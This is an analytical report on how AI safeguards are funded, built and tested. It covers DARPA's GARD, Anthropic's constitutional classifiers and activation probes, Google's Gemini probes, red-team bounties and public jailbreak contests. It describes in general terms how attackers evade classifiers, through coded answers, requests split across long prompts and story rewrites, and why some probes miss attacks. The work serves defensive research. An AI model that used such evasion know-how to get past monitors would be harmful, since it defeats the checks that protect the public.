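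### Did anyone use the defences?

Turek said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and that some of its "tools and capabilities" had gone to CDAO. He didn't say which defences were among them or name a military system that uses one. The testing tools have a much clearer record, with named products, a second contract and a place on JATIC's list.

The defences may still have been used. A military office has good reason to keep quiet about what protects its drones, and a contractor may have put a GARD method into its own products without announcing it. GARD also met one of its original aims, which was to build a better testbed. The evidence is weakest for the aim that would have mattered most to a user, a new generation of defences that hold against broad categories of attack.

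Evidence about later use of the tools is mixed. ART was one of the five active projects in the January 2026 count, and it gained 837 GitHub stars in 2025, close to its best year. Interest in its older rivals fell sharply, with CleverHans, for example, gaining 972 stars in 2019 and 221 in 2025. But stars measure attention, and Owotogbe and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of adoption. The OECD's *IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI tools, lists no use cases, but this is weak evidence against adoption, since it may only mean that nobody submitted one. One documented use is in research, where the system built for *CTI4AI* (2022) uses GARD's toolkit to find a model's vulnerabilities and share them as threat reports.

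ART probably lasted because several organisations had a stake in it. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, IBM's team continued to lead development after the move. The Linux Foundation provided hosting that didn't depend on DARPA's budget. Even so, the 903 problem reports that ART's maintainers have closed stayed open for an average of 173 days, so a company that relies on ART should expect to fix urgent faults itself.

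GARD also shows how a slow programme can miss a change in the field. DARPA planned it around models that read images, before much of the field turned to language models. Only 3 of the 28 tools in the GitHub study target these. (DARPA has since started SABER, which concerns red teams for military AI.)

### Other ways to pay

Other sources of money cover different parts of the work. The terms vary between individual awards, so the table gives the usual arrangement.

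| Source of money | What it pays for | Who owns the result | How long it lasts | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government research programme, such as GARD | Research, prototypes, shared test tools | Usually the contractor, with a licence for the government | About four years | Another agency or a company has to take over |
| US small-business award | A small company's prototype | The company | Up to about three years over two phases | The company needs customers or investors |
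| Safety grant from a government or charity | One research project | Usually the researchers' institution | Often one or two years | The researchers apply again |
| In-house research team | Development, testing and upkeep | The AI company | As long as the product needs it | The company can withdraw the defence |
| Purchase of a start-up | A working product and its staff | The buyer | As long as the buyer sells it | Customers have to switch |

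IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched TrojAI in 2019 to find ways to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the programme's tests and published the scores. As with GARD, the public could at least use the testing tools.

The US National Science Foundation went further towards products by offering transition-to-practice awards within its cybersecurity programme, which paid researchers to develop an existing result and try it in a working environment. Such an award could cover much of the £600,000 in the shop's case, but the grant had an end date, so the £250,000 a year would still need another source of funding.

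The US small-business programmes, SBIR and STTR, divide the work into phases. A first award, ordinarily up to about $300,000, tests whether an idea is feasible, and a second, up to about $2 million, pays for a prototype. In the third phase the company sells its product without funding from the programmes. A defence that mainly protects the public may not find a buyer at that stage, though one built for the Pentagon may. Congress must also renew the programmes' legal authority. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, which stopped new awards, so an applicant should check that it is in force before relying on an award.

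British grants have been smaller. In October 2024 the UK AI Security Institute opened a first round of £4 million for research on making society more resilient to AI risks, with up to £200,000 for each project. At the shop's rates, the largest of those grants would pay for less than ten months of upkeep. In November 2024 the UK government also announced £8.22 million for the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together universities, intelligence agencies and companies. Academics rarely see the attacks that agencies and companies see, and working together could help with that in a way a grant can't.

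Philanthropic funding also goes mostly to research. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in a 2025 call for technical safety research that included work on jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund to support independent research. The fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those four companies and charitable donors. That was about as much as GARD's budget request for a single year.

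### When a company owns the defence

An in-house team avoids most of the funding gap because one employer pays for the research, the product and the repairs. Google could take an idea from CaMeL, a design from its own laboratory, and build part of it into Chrome without a new grant or licence. The team can also see real traffic and the model's internal states. But outsiders get only what the company decides to publish, and the company can drop a defence without telling anyone.

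Start-ups can pass a defence to many customers at once. In August 2024 the network company Cisco announced that it would buy Robust Intelligence, which Harvard professor Yaron Singer co-founded to test and protect AI models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, agreed to buy Protect AI in April 2025. Check Point, a competitor of Palo Alto Networks, agreed to buy Lakera in September 2025. Lakera runs an online game that invites players to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. The game gave Lakera a steady supply of attacks from people who were really trying, which few academic groups have.

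These purchases show there is a market for AI defences, but they are little evidence of how well the defences work. Protect AI's detector was among the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. A buyer may reasonably want a product that stops casual attacks, the team that built it, or something to offer customers who ask about AI security.

Tools built by companies can also go unmaintained. Owotogbe and colleagues label seven tools as industry projects in their table, although they count only five in their text. Of the seven, two were active in January 2026, four were inactive, and one had been archived by its owner. Three of the 20 tools labelled academic were active. These numbers are too small to show that companies maintain their tools better.

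### The case for public money

The economic argument for public funding is that a defence's total benefit may exceed its cost even when no single user would gain enough to pay for it alone. The detector costs £2.25 million over five years. Suppose it would save each of 100 shops £40,000. The total benefit would be £4 million, but no single shop would pay for the detector.

A start-up can solve this particular problem. If it charges £30,000 and 75 shops sign up, it covers its costs and each shop still gains £10,000. Security companies have been buying roughly this kind of business, so a government that paid for another such detector might only be competing with them. The companies would also have better data and could update their products sooner, which matters because an attacker needs only to find the next weakness. GARD took about five years from announcement to hand-over.

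The market works much less well when the people who benefit aren't the customers. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving out a weapons recipe protects strangers, who pay nothing for it. The chatbot's owner has some reason to install the filter, such as protecting its own reputation or avoiding regulation, but these benefits may be worth far less to the owner than preventing the harm is worth to everyone else. Companies also have little reason to pay for a public test that might make their own product look bad. And a free tool such as Armory is hard to charge for, because anyone can copy it.

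The case for public money is therefore strong for independent tests, shared tools and protection against harm to outsiders, but weak for a detector tuned to one company's chatbot. GARD's record fits this fairly well, since another user adopted its test tools and there is no comparable public record of anyone adopting its defences, but one programme is not enough evidence to be sure.

Even where public money makes sense, a funder has to choose between starting more projects and maintaining an existing one. At the shop's prices, £2.25 million would pay for either five research grants, with £250,000 left over, or one detector from the first experiment through five years of service. A funder that counts publications will prefer the five grants. ART needed less public money than this choice implies because IBM kept its own staff on the project, but its upkeep therefore depends heavily on IBM's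 continued interest.

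## Meeting a product's limits on cost, delay and wrongful refusals

A defence with a paid team behind it still has to fit the product. Users expect a chatbot to start answering at once and to answer every harmless question, and the company expects the safeguard to cost much less than the model it protects. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described how they met limits like these. Both started with a method that did well in tests and had to rebuild it for ordinary traffic.

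### A written list of what to block

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what a model may and may not discuss. The version for chemical weapons forbids subjects such as acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. It permits others, including high-school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned this list into a safeguard in four steps.

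1. A language model without safety training writes requests on every subject in the list, along with answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a subject in many forms.
3. The researchers add a pool of harmless conversations, which they collected from contractors because they did not want to use customers' data for this.
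4. They train two language models on the result. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, the output classifier reads the model's answer, and either can block.

When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate fresh examples without collecting any by hand.

The permitted half also helps to catch attacks. A company sets a classifier's threshold, the score above which a request is blocked, according to how many harmless requests it is willing to block. If chemistry homework scores high, the company has to raise the threshold, and more attacks then get through. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples from the permitted half improved robustness by over 40%.

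Anthropic's output classifier checks each answer as the chatbot writes it, so users don't have to wait for the full answer before seeing any of it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate crosses the threshold. Another design was more accurate in tests, but the researchers didn't use it because it was harder to run on unfinished answers. Users can still see some harmful text before the classifier stops an answer. Of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 already contained harmful information when the classifier stopped them.

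### What the first version cost

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which was too much for any product. The researchers improved it by using smaller models as classifiers, lengthening the permitted list and resetting the thresholds. The new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of computation by 23.7%.

The rate fell from 44% partly because the improved version covered only chemical weapons, whereas the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones. With the prototype's list, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38% figure is also rough. It represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.55% from sampling error alone.

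The 23.7% is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices and the length of 1,000 real exchanges. The average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input, including any documents and earlier conversation, and 607 tokens of answer. The input classifier therefore processed about 97% of the tokens, and nearly all the extra cost came from processing long prompts a second time.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that these drawbacks made the models more expensive to use and frustrated people with innocent questions. The average refusal rate understates the frustration because the refusals mostly affected people asking about chemistry. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model would have answered. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very hard science test, they blocked 26%.

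If a chatbot wrongly refuses 0.38% of questions, a chemistry student who asks 30 questions in a week has about an 11% chance of at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.9962³⁰). At a rate of 3.4%, the chance is about 65%. A company that looks only at the average rate might not notice that its chatbot has become much less useful for a chemistry course. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, but they also cost more to run.

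### Reading the answer with the question

The two-classifier design also had a weakness. The output classifier never read the prompt, so an attacker could set up a code there and receive an answer that looked innocent by itself. Other attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a long prompt, which made the request hard for the input classifier to recognise. These attacks make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA's hardest subset correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker could find a version that reduces the model's capability less.

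Anthropic replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it. A coded answer is much easier to recognise when the classifier can also see the message that set up the code. The existing input classifier worked well when the researchers gave it the answer too, so they didn't need a new training method. Paid red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as they did in the older design.

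The exchange classifier improved security but made the cost problem worse, because it cost about 50% more than the system it replaced. The old output classifier was a small model, while the new classifier was a larger one, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, that had to read every answer as well as every prompt.

### Screening everything cheaply first

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so a full examination of every exchange wastes money. Anthropic's next version was a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange, and a larger one checks only those that the small one finds suspicious. Suppose the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. The small one costs about a third as much and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost per exchange is

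1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433.

The small classifier accounts for (1/3) / 0.433, or 77%, of the total, which agrees with the paper's own figure.

The small classifier can be oversensitive because it only sends the exchanges it flags to the larger classifier for a second check. Users don't notice this check, but they would leave if the small classifier blocked the 10% of exchanges it flags. Running the larger classifier only on flagged exchanges saves computation, but an attack that the small one misses never reaches the larger one. If the small classifier flags 98% of attacks and the larger one catches 95% of those, together they catch about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal collection.

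The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. Moving the larger classifier to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and running it more efficiently had already cut its cost by a factor of three. The cascade therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 calculated above (1 / 0.433). A team that copies the cascade without the other engineering work should expect a much smaller saving.

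*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines the conversations that do. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for jailbreak attempts directly.

### A classifier inside the model

The first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, so making the second stage free would have saved less than a quarter. Anthropic therefore needed a cheaper way to screen everything, which it got by reusing computation the main model was already doing.

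A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, one list for each layer of its calculation. An activation probe uses these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score for that point in the text:

z(t) = W·ψ(t) + b

Here ψ(t) stands for the model's internal numbers at token t, W for the weights, and b for a constant. A score above zero means the probe rates the exchange as more likely harmful than not.

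A single odd word can produce a high score in a harmless text, so during training the researchers average the scores of the last M tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − M + 1)] / M

Averaging scores over M = 16 tokens worked best. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores +10, the average is (−30 + 10) / 16 = −1.25, so the answer continues. Without averaging, the +10 would cut it off. If 16 tokens in a row score +1, the average is +1 and the probe flags the answer. In live use, a running average serves the same purpose, and only one number has to be stored between tokens.

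Training a probe to judge unfinished text raises a further difficulty. The training label covers the whole exchange, yet a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. If two conversations share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared part. The researchers instead weight each token's contribution to the training error by

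w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ), summed over all tokens s.

With τ = 1, the value they used, a token with an average score of +3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The probe can therefore give the innocent opening of a harmful conversation a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, most of the penalty comes from the worst false alarm, which suits a product where one false alarm ends the answer. In tests, averaging and weighting each led to fewer successful attacks, and using both worked best.

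The probe takes very little compute to run. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the paper estimates that a probe on all 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. On a fixed set of about 7,000 red-teaming attempts, a probe nearly matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

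However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. It also depends on the internal numbers of one model, so the company has to train a new probe whenever it releases a new model, while a separate classifier can stay in place.

### The system that Anthropic put together

In the January 2026 system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

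final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the threshold were zero, an exchange with a probe score of +2 and a classifier score of −3 would get a combined score of 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the user would receive the answer. If the classifier score were −1 instead, the combined score would be 1.10 − 0.45 = +0.65, and the system would block the exchange.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, although all were trained on the same kind of data. In tests, the probe combined with one classifier stopped more attacks than two classifiers did, at lower cost.

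The table shows how cost and refusals changed, taking Anthropic's recent rebuild of the two-classifier design as 100%.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system cost less than one-fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier, and 3.5% as much as the rebuilt two-classifier design. If that design added about as much to the main model's running cost as the 2025 version did (23.7%), the last system adds only about 0.8%, which is hardly a reason to leave it off.

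The new design accounts for less of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% than it appears to, because the rebuilt two-classifier system already refused only 0.073%. That earlier drop is probably due to stricter calibration. Anthropic set the rebuilt classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, whereas the thresholds for the 2025 version could allow refusals of up to 5% of single questions from the same collection. Small differences between the rows mean little, because the systems guarded different models in different weeks and the 0.050% comes from a shadow deployment.

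At face value, the last step raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.050%. An alternative abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the conference's website presents the cascade without probes, at 0.036%, as the production system. On ten million exchanges a day, the last step would add 1,400 refusals while cutting the safeguard's cost by a factor of eight. Most companies would probably accept that trade-off, though users who are wrongly refused, such as the chemistry student, might not.

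### How many flags are real attacks?

If a service handles ten million exchanges a day, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 38,000 flags, and 0.05% means 5,000. If the safeguard catches 90% of real attacks at either rate, the share of flags that are real attacks (precision) depends mostly on how many attackers there are.

| Real attacks per day | Attacks caught | Share of 38,000 flags | Share of 5,000 flags |
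|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2.4% | 18% |

Even with the better system, if 1,000 of a day's ten million exchanges are attacks, more than four in five flags are mistakes. The classifier can still be a good one, because it wrongly flags only about 4,100 of the 9,999,000 harmless exchanges, or 0.04%.

Precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are real attacks, should determine how a company responds to a flag. Wrongly cutting off one answer does little harm, because the user can rephrase the question. Banning an account on a single flag would be much worse, because in the case with 100 attacks, about 98 of every 100 flagged exchanges are innocent. The company could wait for repeated flags, but a chemistry student asking innocent questions will also be flagged repeatedly.

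Having people check every flag is expensive. At five minutes each, 5,000 flags take about 417 hours, or an eight-hour day for 52 people. Checking 38,000 flags in a day would take nearly 400 people. The lower refusal rate spares users refusals and also makes human review conceivable for a large company.

### Why probes failed on long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind applied the same kind of probe to a different problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects. The researchers trained their probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in long stretches of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these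 requests.

The averaging causes the failure. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score +5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (1,000 − 800) / 1,000 = +0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the same request.

An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look important, but in a long enough prompt the ordinary tokens still outweigh them. If each suspicious token gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 200 suspicious tokens hold 99% of the weight in the short prompt and about 8% in the long one. In the tests, an attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the long attacks.

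The researchers' answer was an aggregation method they call MultiMax. The probe has several heads, each with its own learned weights, and its score is

f = Σ over heads h of max over tokens j of (v(h)·y(j)),

where y(j) represents the model's internal numbers at token j after some processing, and v(h) the weights of head h. Each head keeps only its highest score in the whole prompt. Harmless code can't dilute a maximum, however much of it there is, and the MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks.

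A maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59%. In the tests, the MultiMax probe flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a variant with twice as many heads flagged 82%.

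Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a compromise for their further experiments, a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. A harmful request can still stand out in a long prompt, but a single odd token has less influence. Anthropic's average over 16 tokens serves much the same purpose.

Training on long prompts from the start worked slightly better overall. But the model's activations for millions of tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, and the extra data handling made training 22 times as expensive. A company that trained one probe and kept it for years might accept that expense, but it is harder to justify for a team that tries many designs and has to retrain for each new model.

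The table compares some of the results. Each figure is an error rate, so lower is better. "Rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
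| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

No row is best in every column, so someone has to decide which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues gave false positives on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2. Flash then had a weighted error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%, though the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. In an earlier version, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1, a probe of the selected design did better than Flash, with an error of 0.88% against 1.32%, but it missed 70% of the rewritten attacks. The researchers raised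 the weight because the probes were missing so many attacks. A company that copies the method should choose its own weights before it looks at the results.

The selected probe's 0.7% error rate on ordinary short prompts is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because Google's figure comes from a test made up entirely of coding prompts, which resemble cyberattacks more than most traffic does. Still, at ten million exchanges a day, a 0.7% error rate would produce 70,000 wrongful flags daily, so a probe with this rate could hardly block requests by itself.

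### Two thresholds and an unsolved problem

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The system lets a request through if its probe score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Only requests that score in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a second check. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can clear an exchange or send it to a larger classifier, but can't block it alone.

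The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. It can beat Flash because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, particularly when the probe's score is extreme. Past a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse. The margins of error are wide, however, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix.

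Kramár and colleagues advise caution about sending a random selection of borderline requests to the larger model to stay within a fixed budget, because an attacker could repeat the same request until it was not selected. Fixed thresholds remove that opportunity, and the cascade with the lowest error needs no randomness.

Their work informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini, but they acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used published jailbreak techniques, but 42.5% of those that an attacking model rewrote in a single attempt. Flash missed about half as many of the rewritten attacks, so a larger classifier helps, but missing one in five is still too many to stop a determined attacker. The probes also check only prompts, so catching an answer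 that turns harmful halfway through would need the kind of monitoring that Anthropic built.

### When harmful and harmless requests look alike

Kramár and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because it is hard. A bank's engineer and a thief may both paste in the code of a login page and ask where its weaknesses are. If they type the same words, any classifier that reads only those words, however good, will give both requests the same score. Whatever the threshold, the system will either refuse both people or help both. Chemical weapons are easier in this respect because few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to produce one.

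Suppose a service receives 100,000 security requests a day, 100 of them from attackers, and uses a classifier with the selected probe's error rates on short prompts. The classifier would stop about 91 of the 100 attacks, but it would also block about 6,700 legitimate requests, many of them from people trying to protect systems from such attacks.

The company can reduce this loss by finding out who is asking. For example, it might check the identity and employer of security professionals and give those it approves a less restricted version. If the people who make 80% of the legitimate requests move to that version and no attacker does, the filter on the public version still stops 91 attacks but wrongly blocks only about 1,340 requests.

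Such access tiers exclude some people who should qualify. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may have no employer to vouch for her, though her code may need checking as much as a bank's. Vetting also takes staff and time. Approved accounts are more valuable to steal because they have fewer restrictions than the public version, so the company has to keep monitoring approved users.

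## Testing the defence under real conditions

A safeguard can meet a product's limits on cost and refusals and still fail against the first person who seriously tries to get past it. Developers test for this, but tests that more closely resemble real use cost more and are harder to repeat. The table lists six kinds of test, roughly from least to most realistic.

| Test | What it brings in | What it measures well | What it can miss |
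|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | A stored set of old attacks | Whether a new version beats the last one | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |
| Paid red team | People who adapt to the defence | How much effort a break takes | Attackers with other skills or tools |
| Public challenge | Many more attackers | Unusual ideas | Attackers who keep their methods to themselves |
| Shadow deployment | Real users' traffic | False positives and running cost | Attacks that the safeguard doesn't flag |
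| Government test before release | Experts with inside access | Flaws that outsiders would need a long time to find | Whatever the company doesn't open to them |
| Field exercise | A complete machine in a realistic setting | Whether an attack changes the outcome of a mission | How other machines would fare elsewhere |

### Replaying old attacks

A team can replay a fixed benchmark after every change to its software. When Anthropic compared its activation probe with separate classifiers, it replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It left out exchanges from anyone whose attempts had been used to train the classifiers, because a classifier that has already learned a person's habits would seem more effective than it is.

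The test still had gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains that the researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the set couldn't test attacks that scatter a request through a longer prompt. When they combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the same exchanges they used to report the result. This favours the defence, though probably only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well. The larger problem is that stored attacks can't adapt to the defence being tested.

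### Paying people to break it

Anthropic's first large test with human attackers used the prototype classifiers, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report flaws. According to Anthropic, 183 of them took part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

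No participant got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attempt, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in their summary is a cautious figure from the low end of that range.

One report appeared to succeed, but the researchers traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which continued to send up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. Because the classifier had flagged the answer correctly, a benchmark that scored only the classifier would have recorded a success for the defence. Testing the complete service, as a customer would use it, exposed the fault.

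The later campaigns followed much the same procedure with eight questions.

1. A red-teamer gets access to the guarded model and looks for one technique that works on all eight.
2. He submits the technique and reports how many hours it took him to develop.
3. Language models grade each answer against a checklist, which they have drawn up from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passes if it earns at least half the points that the unguarded model earns. If the unguarded answer earns 12 points, the attacker's needs 6.
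4. If at least six of the eight answers pass, Anthropic counts the technique as a high-risk vulnerability.
5. The reward rises with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign.

The checklist makes grading consistent, but it measures how detailed an answer is more than how dangerous it is. An answer can get half the points without including the one step a would-be poisoner couldn't work out himself, and an answer that includes that step can score too low to pass.

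Anthropic compares its systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, because the campaigns differed in size. It counts only attempts by people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, since some participants seemed to be using their access for other things. The last column below gives a 95% interval for each rate, calculated from the published counts.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
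|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

### Why two findings are too few

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt than the older design (the published counts give 2.1). The intervals in the table show that little evidence supports this ratio.

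They come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when it occurs at a steady average rate and one occurrence doesn't affect the next. If a campaign of a given size turns up λ vulnerabilities on average, the chance that it turns up exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

Anthropic found 2 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier over 226,000 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true average in a campaign of that size is 0.24 to 7.2. If the average were 7.2, a result of 2 or fewer would happen about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.24, a result of 2 or more would happen about as often. The interval is equivalent to 0.1 to 3.2 vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts, which contains the whole interval for the older system.

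If the two systems were equally weak, the exchange classifier should have had between 3 and 4 of the 15 high-risk vulnerabilities the campaigns found, because it received about a quarter of the attempts. It would have had 2 or fewer about 25% of the time by chance. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.5 to 19, so the exchange classifier could be anywhere from twice as bad as the old design to 19 times better. Anthropic would need roughly 2.3 million attempts on each system, ten times as many as the exchange classifier received, to have a four-in-five chance of confirming an improvement of the reported size.

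The real uncertainty is probably even larger, because the attempts aren't independent. One red-teamer may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the result depends on a few talented people and which campaign they joined.

The evidence for the three newer designs is stronger when their results are combined. They had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a share that small would arise less than 5% of the time if they were no stronger than the old system. But Anthropic changed the test for the cascade and the final system. It replaced four of the eight questions, let red-teamers see the old questions with their checklists, and paid more for techniques that worked on everything. Those changes should have helped the attackers, which would make the newer systems' results more impressive. The systems also guarded different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet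 4.5, although Anthropic argues that this matters little.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 114 attempts an hour, so they must have automated much of the work. The one high-risk vulnerability took its finder 30 hours. Against the older design, the four techniques that worked on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours each.

Anthropic claims that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system, meaning that no technique produced sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere, its paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions. The red-teamers did find one by that definition, because the single high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight.

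No participant in the cascade's bounty programme found a technique that worked on all eight questions, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. This is perhaps more important than any of the rates, because it means the bounty measured only what its own participants could do for the money on offer. The paper mentions no comparable outside attempt on the final system, so readers can't tell whether such experts failed or never tried.

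### Inviting the public

A public challenge can reach attackers a company wouldn't have thought to invite. Anthropic opened a demonstration of its classifiers to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 (dates reported at the time by The Decoder). Participants had to get past eight levels. The system held for five days. By the end, 339 people had made over 300,000 attempts, four of them had passed all eight levels, and one had found what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak.

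A week of public testing produced what two months of the invited programme had not. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it is one more reason not to treat an unclaimed bounty as proof that a defence is secure. A company that runs a public challenge also risks having its defence broken publicly, which probably deters some companies.

Competitions hosted by a third party can test many models at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one hosted by Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Over two weeks, 464 participants tried to make 13 models carry out 37 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The models came from nine companies, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks.

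The success rate depends on whether one divides by chats or submissions. About 3.2% of chats succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions, because participants could try several times before submitting. A company could honestly quote either figure. Neither rate measures how many separate weaknesses participants found, because the organisers removed only exact copies. An attack with one altered comma counts as new. The average participant held 585 chats and succeeded about 19 times, and many of those successes may be versions of one idea.

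Each participant saw the models under random names, so nobody could target a model because of its reputation. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models to make the comparison fairer. This helps readers rank the models, but a company that sells its model with reasoning on learns less about its own product.

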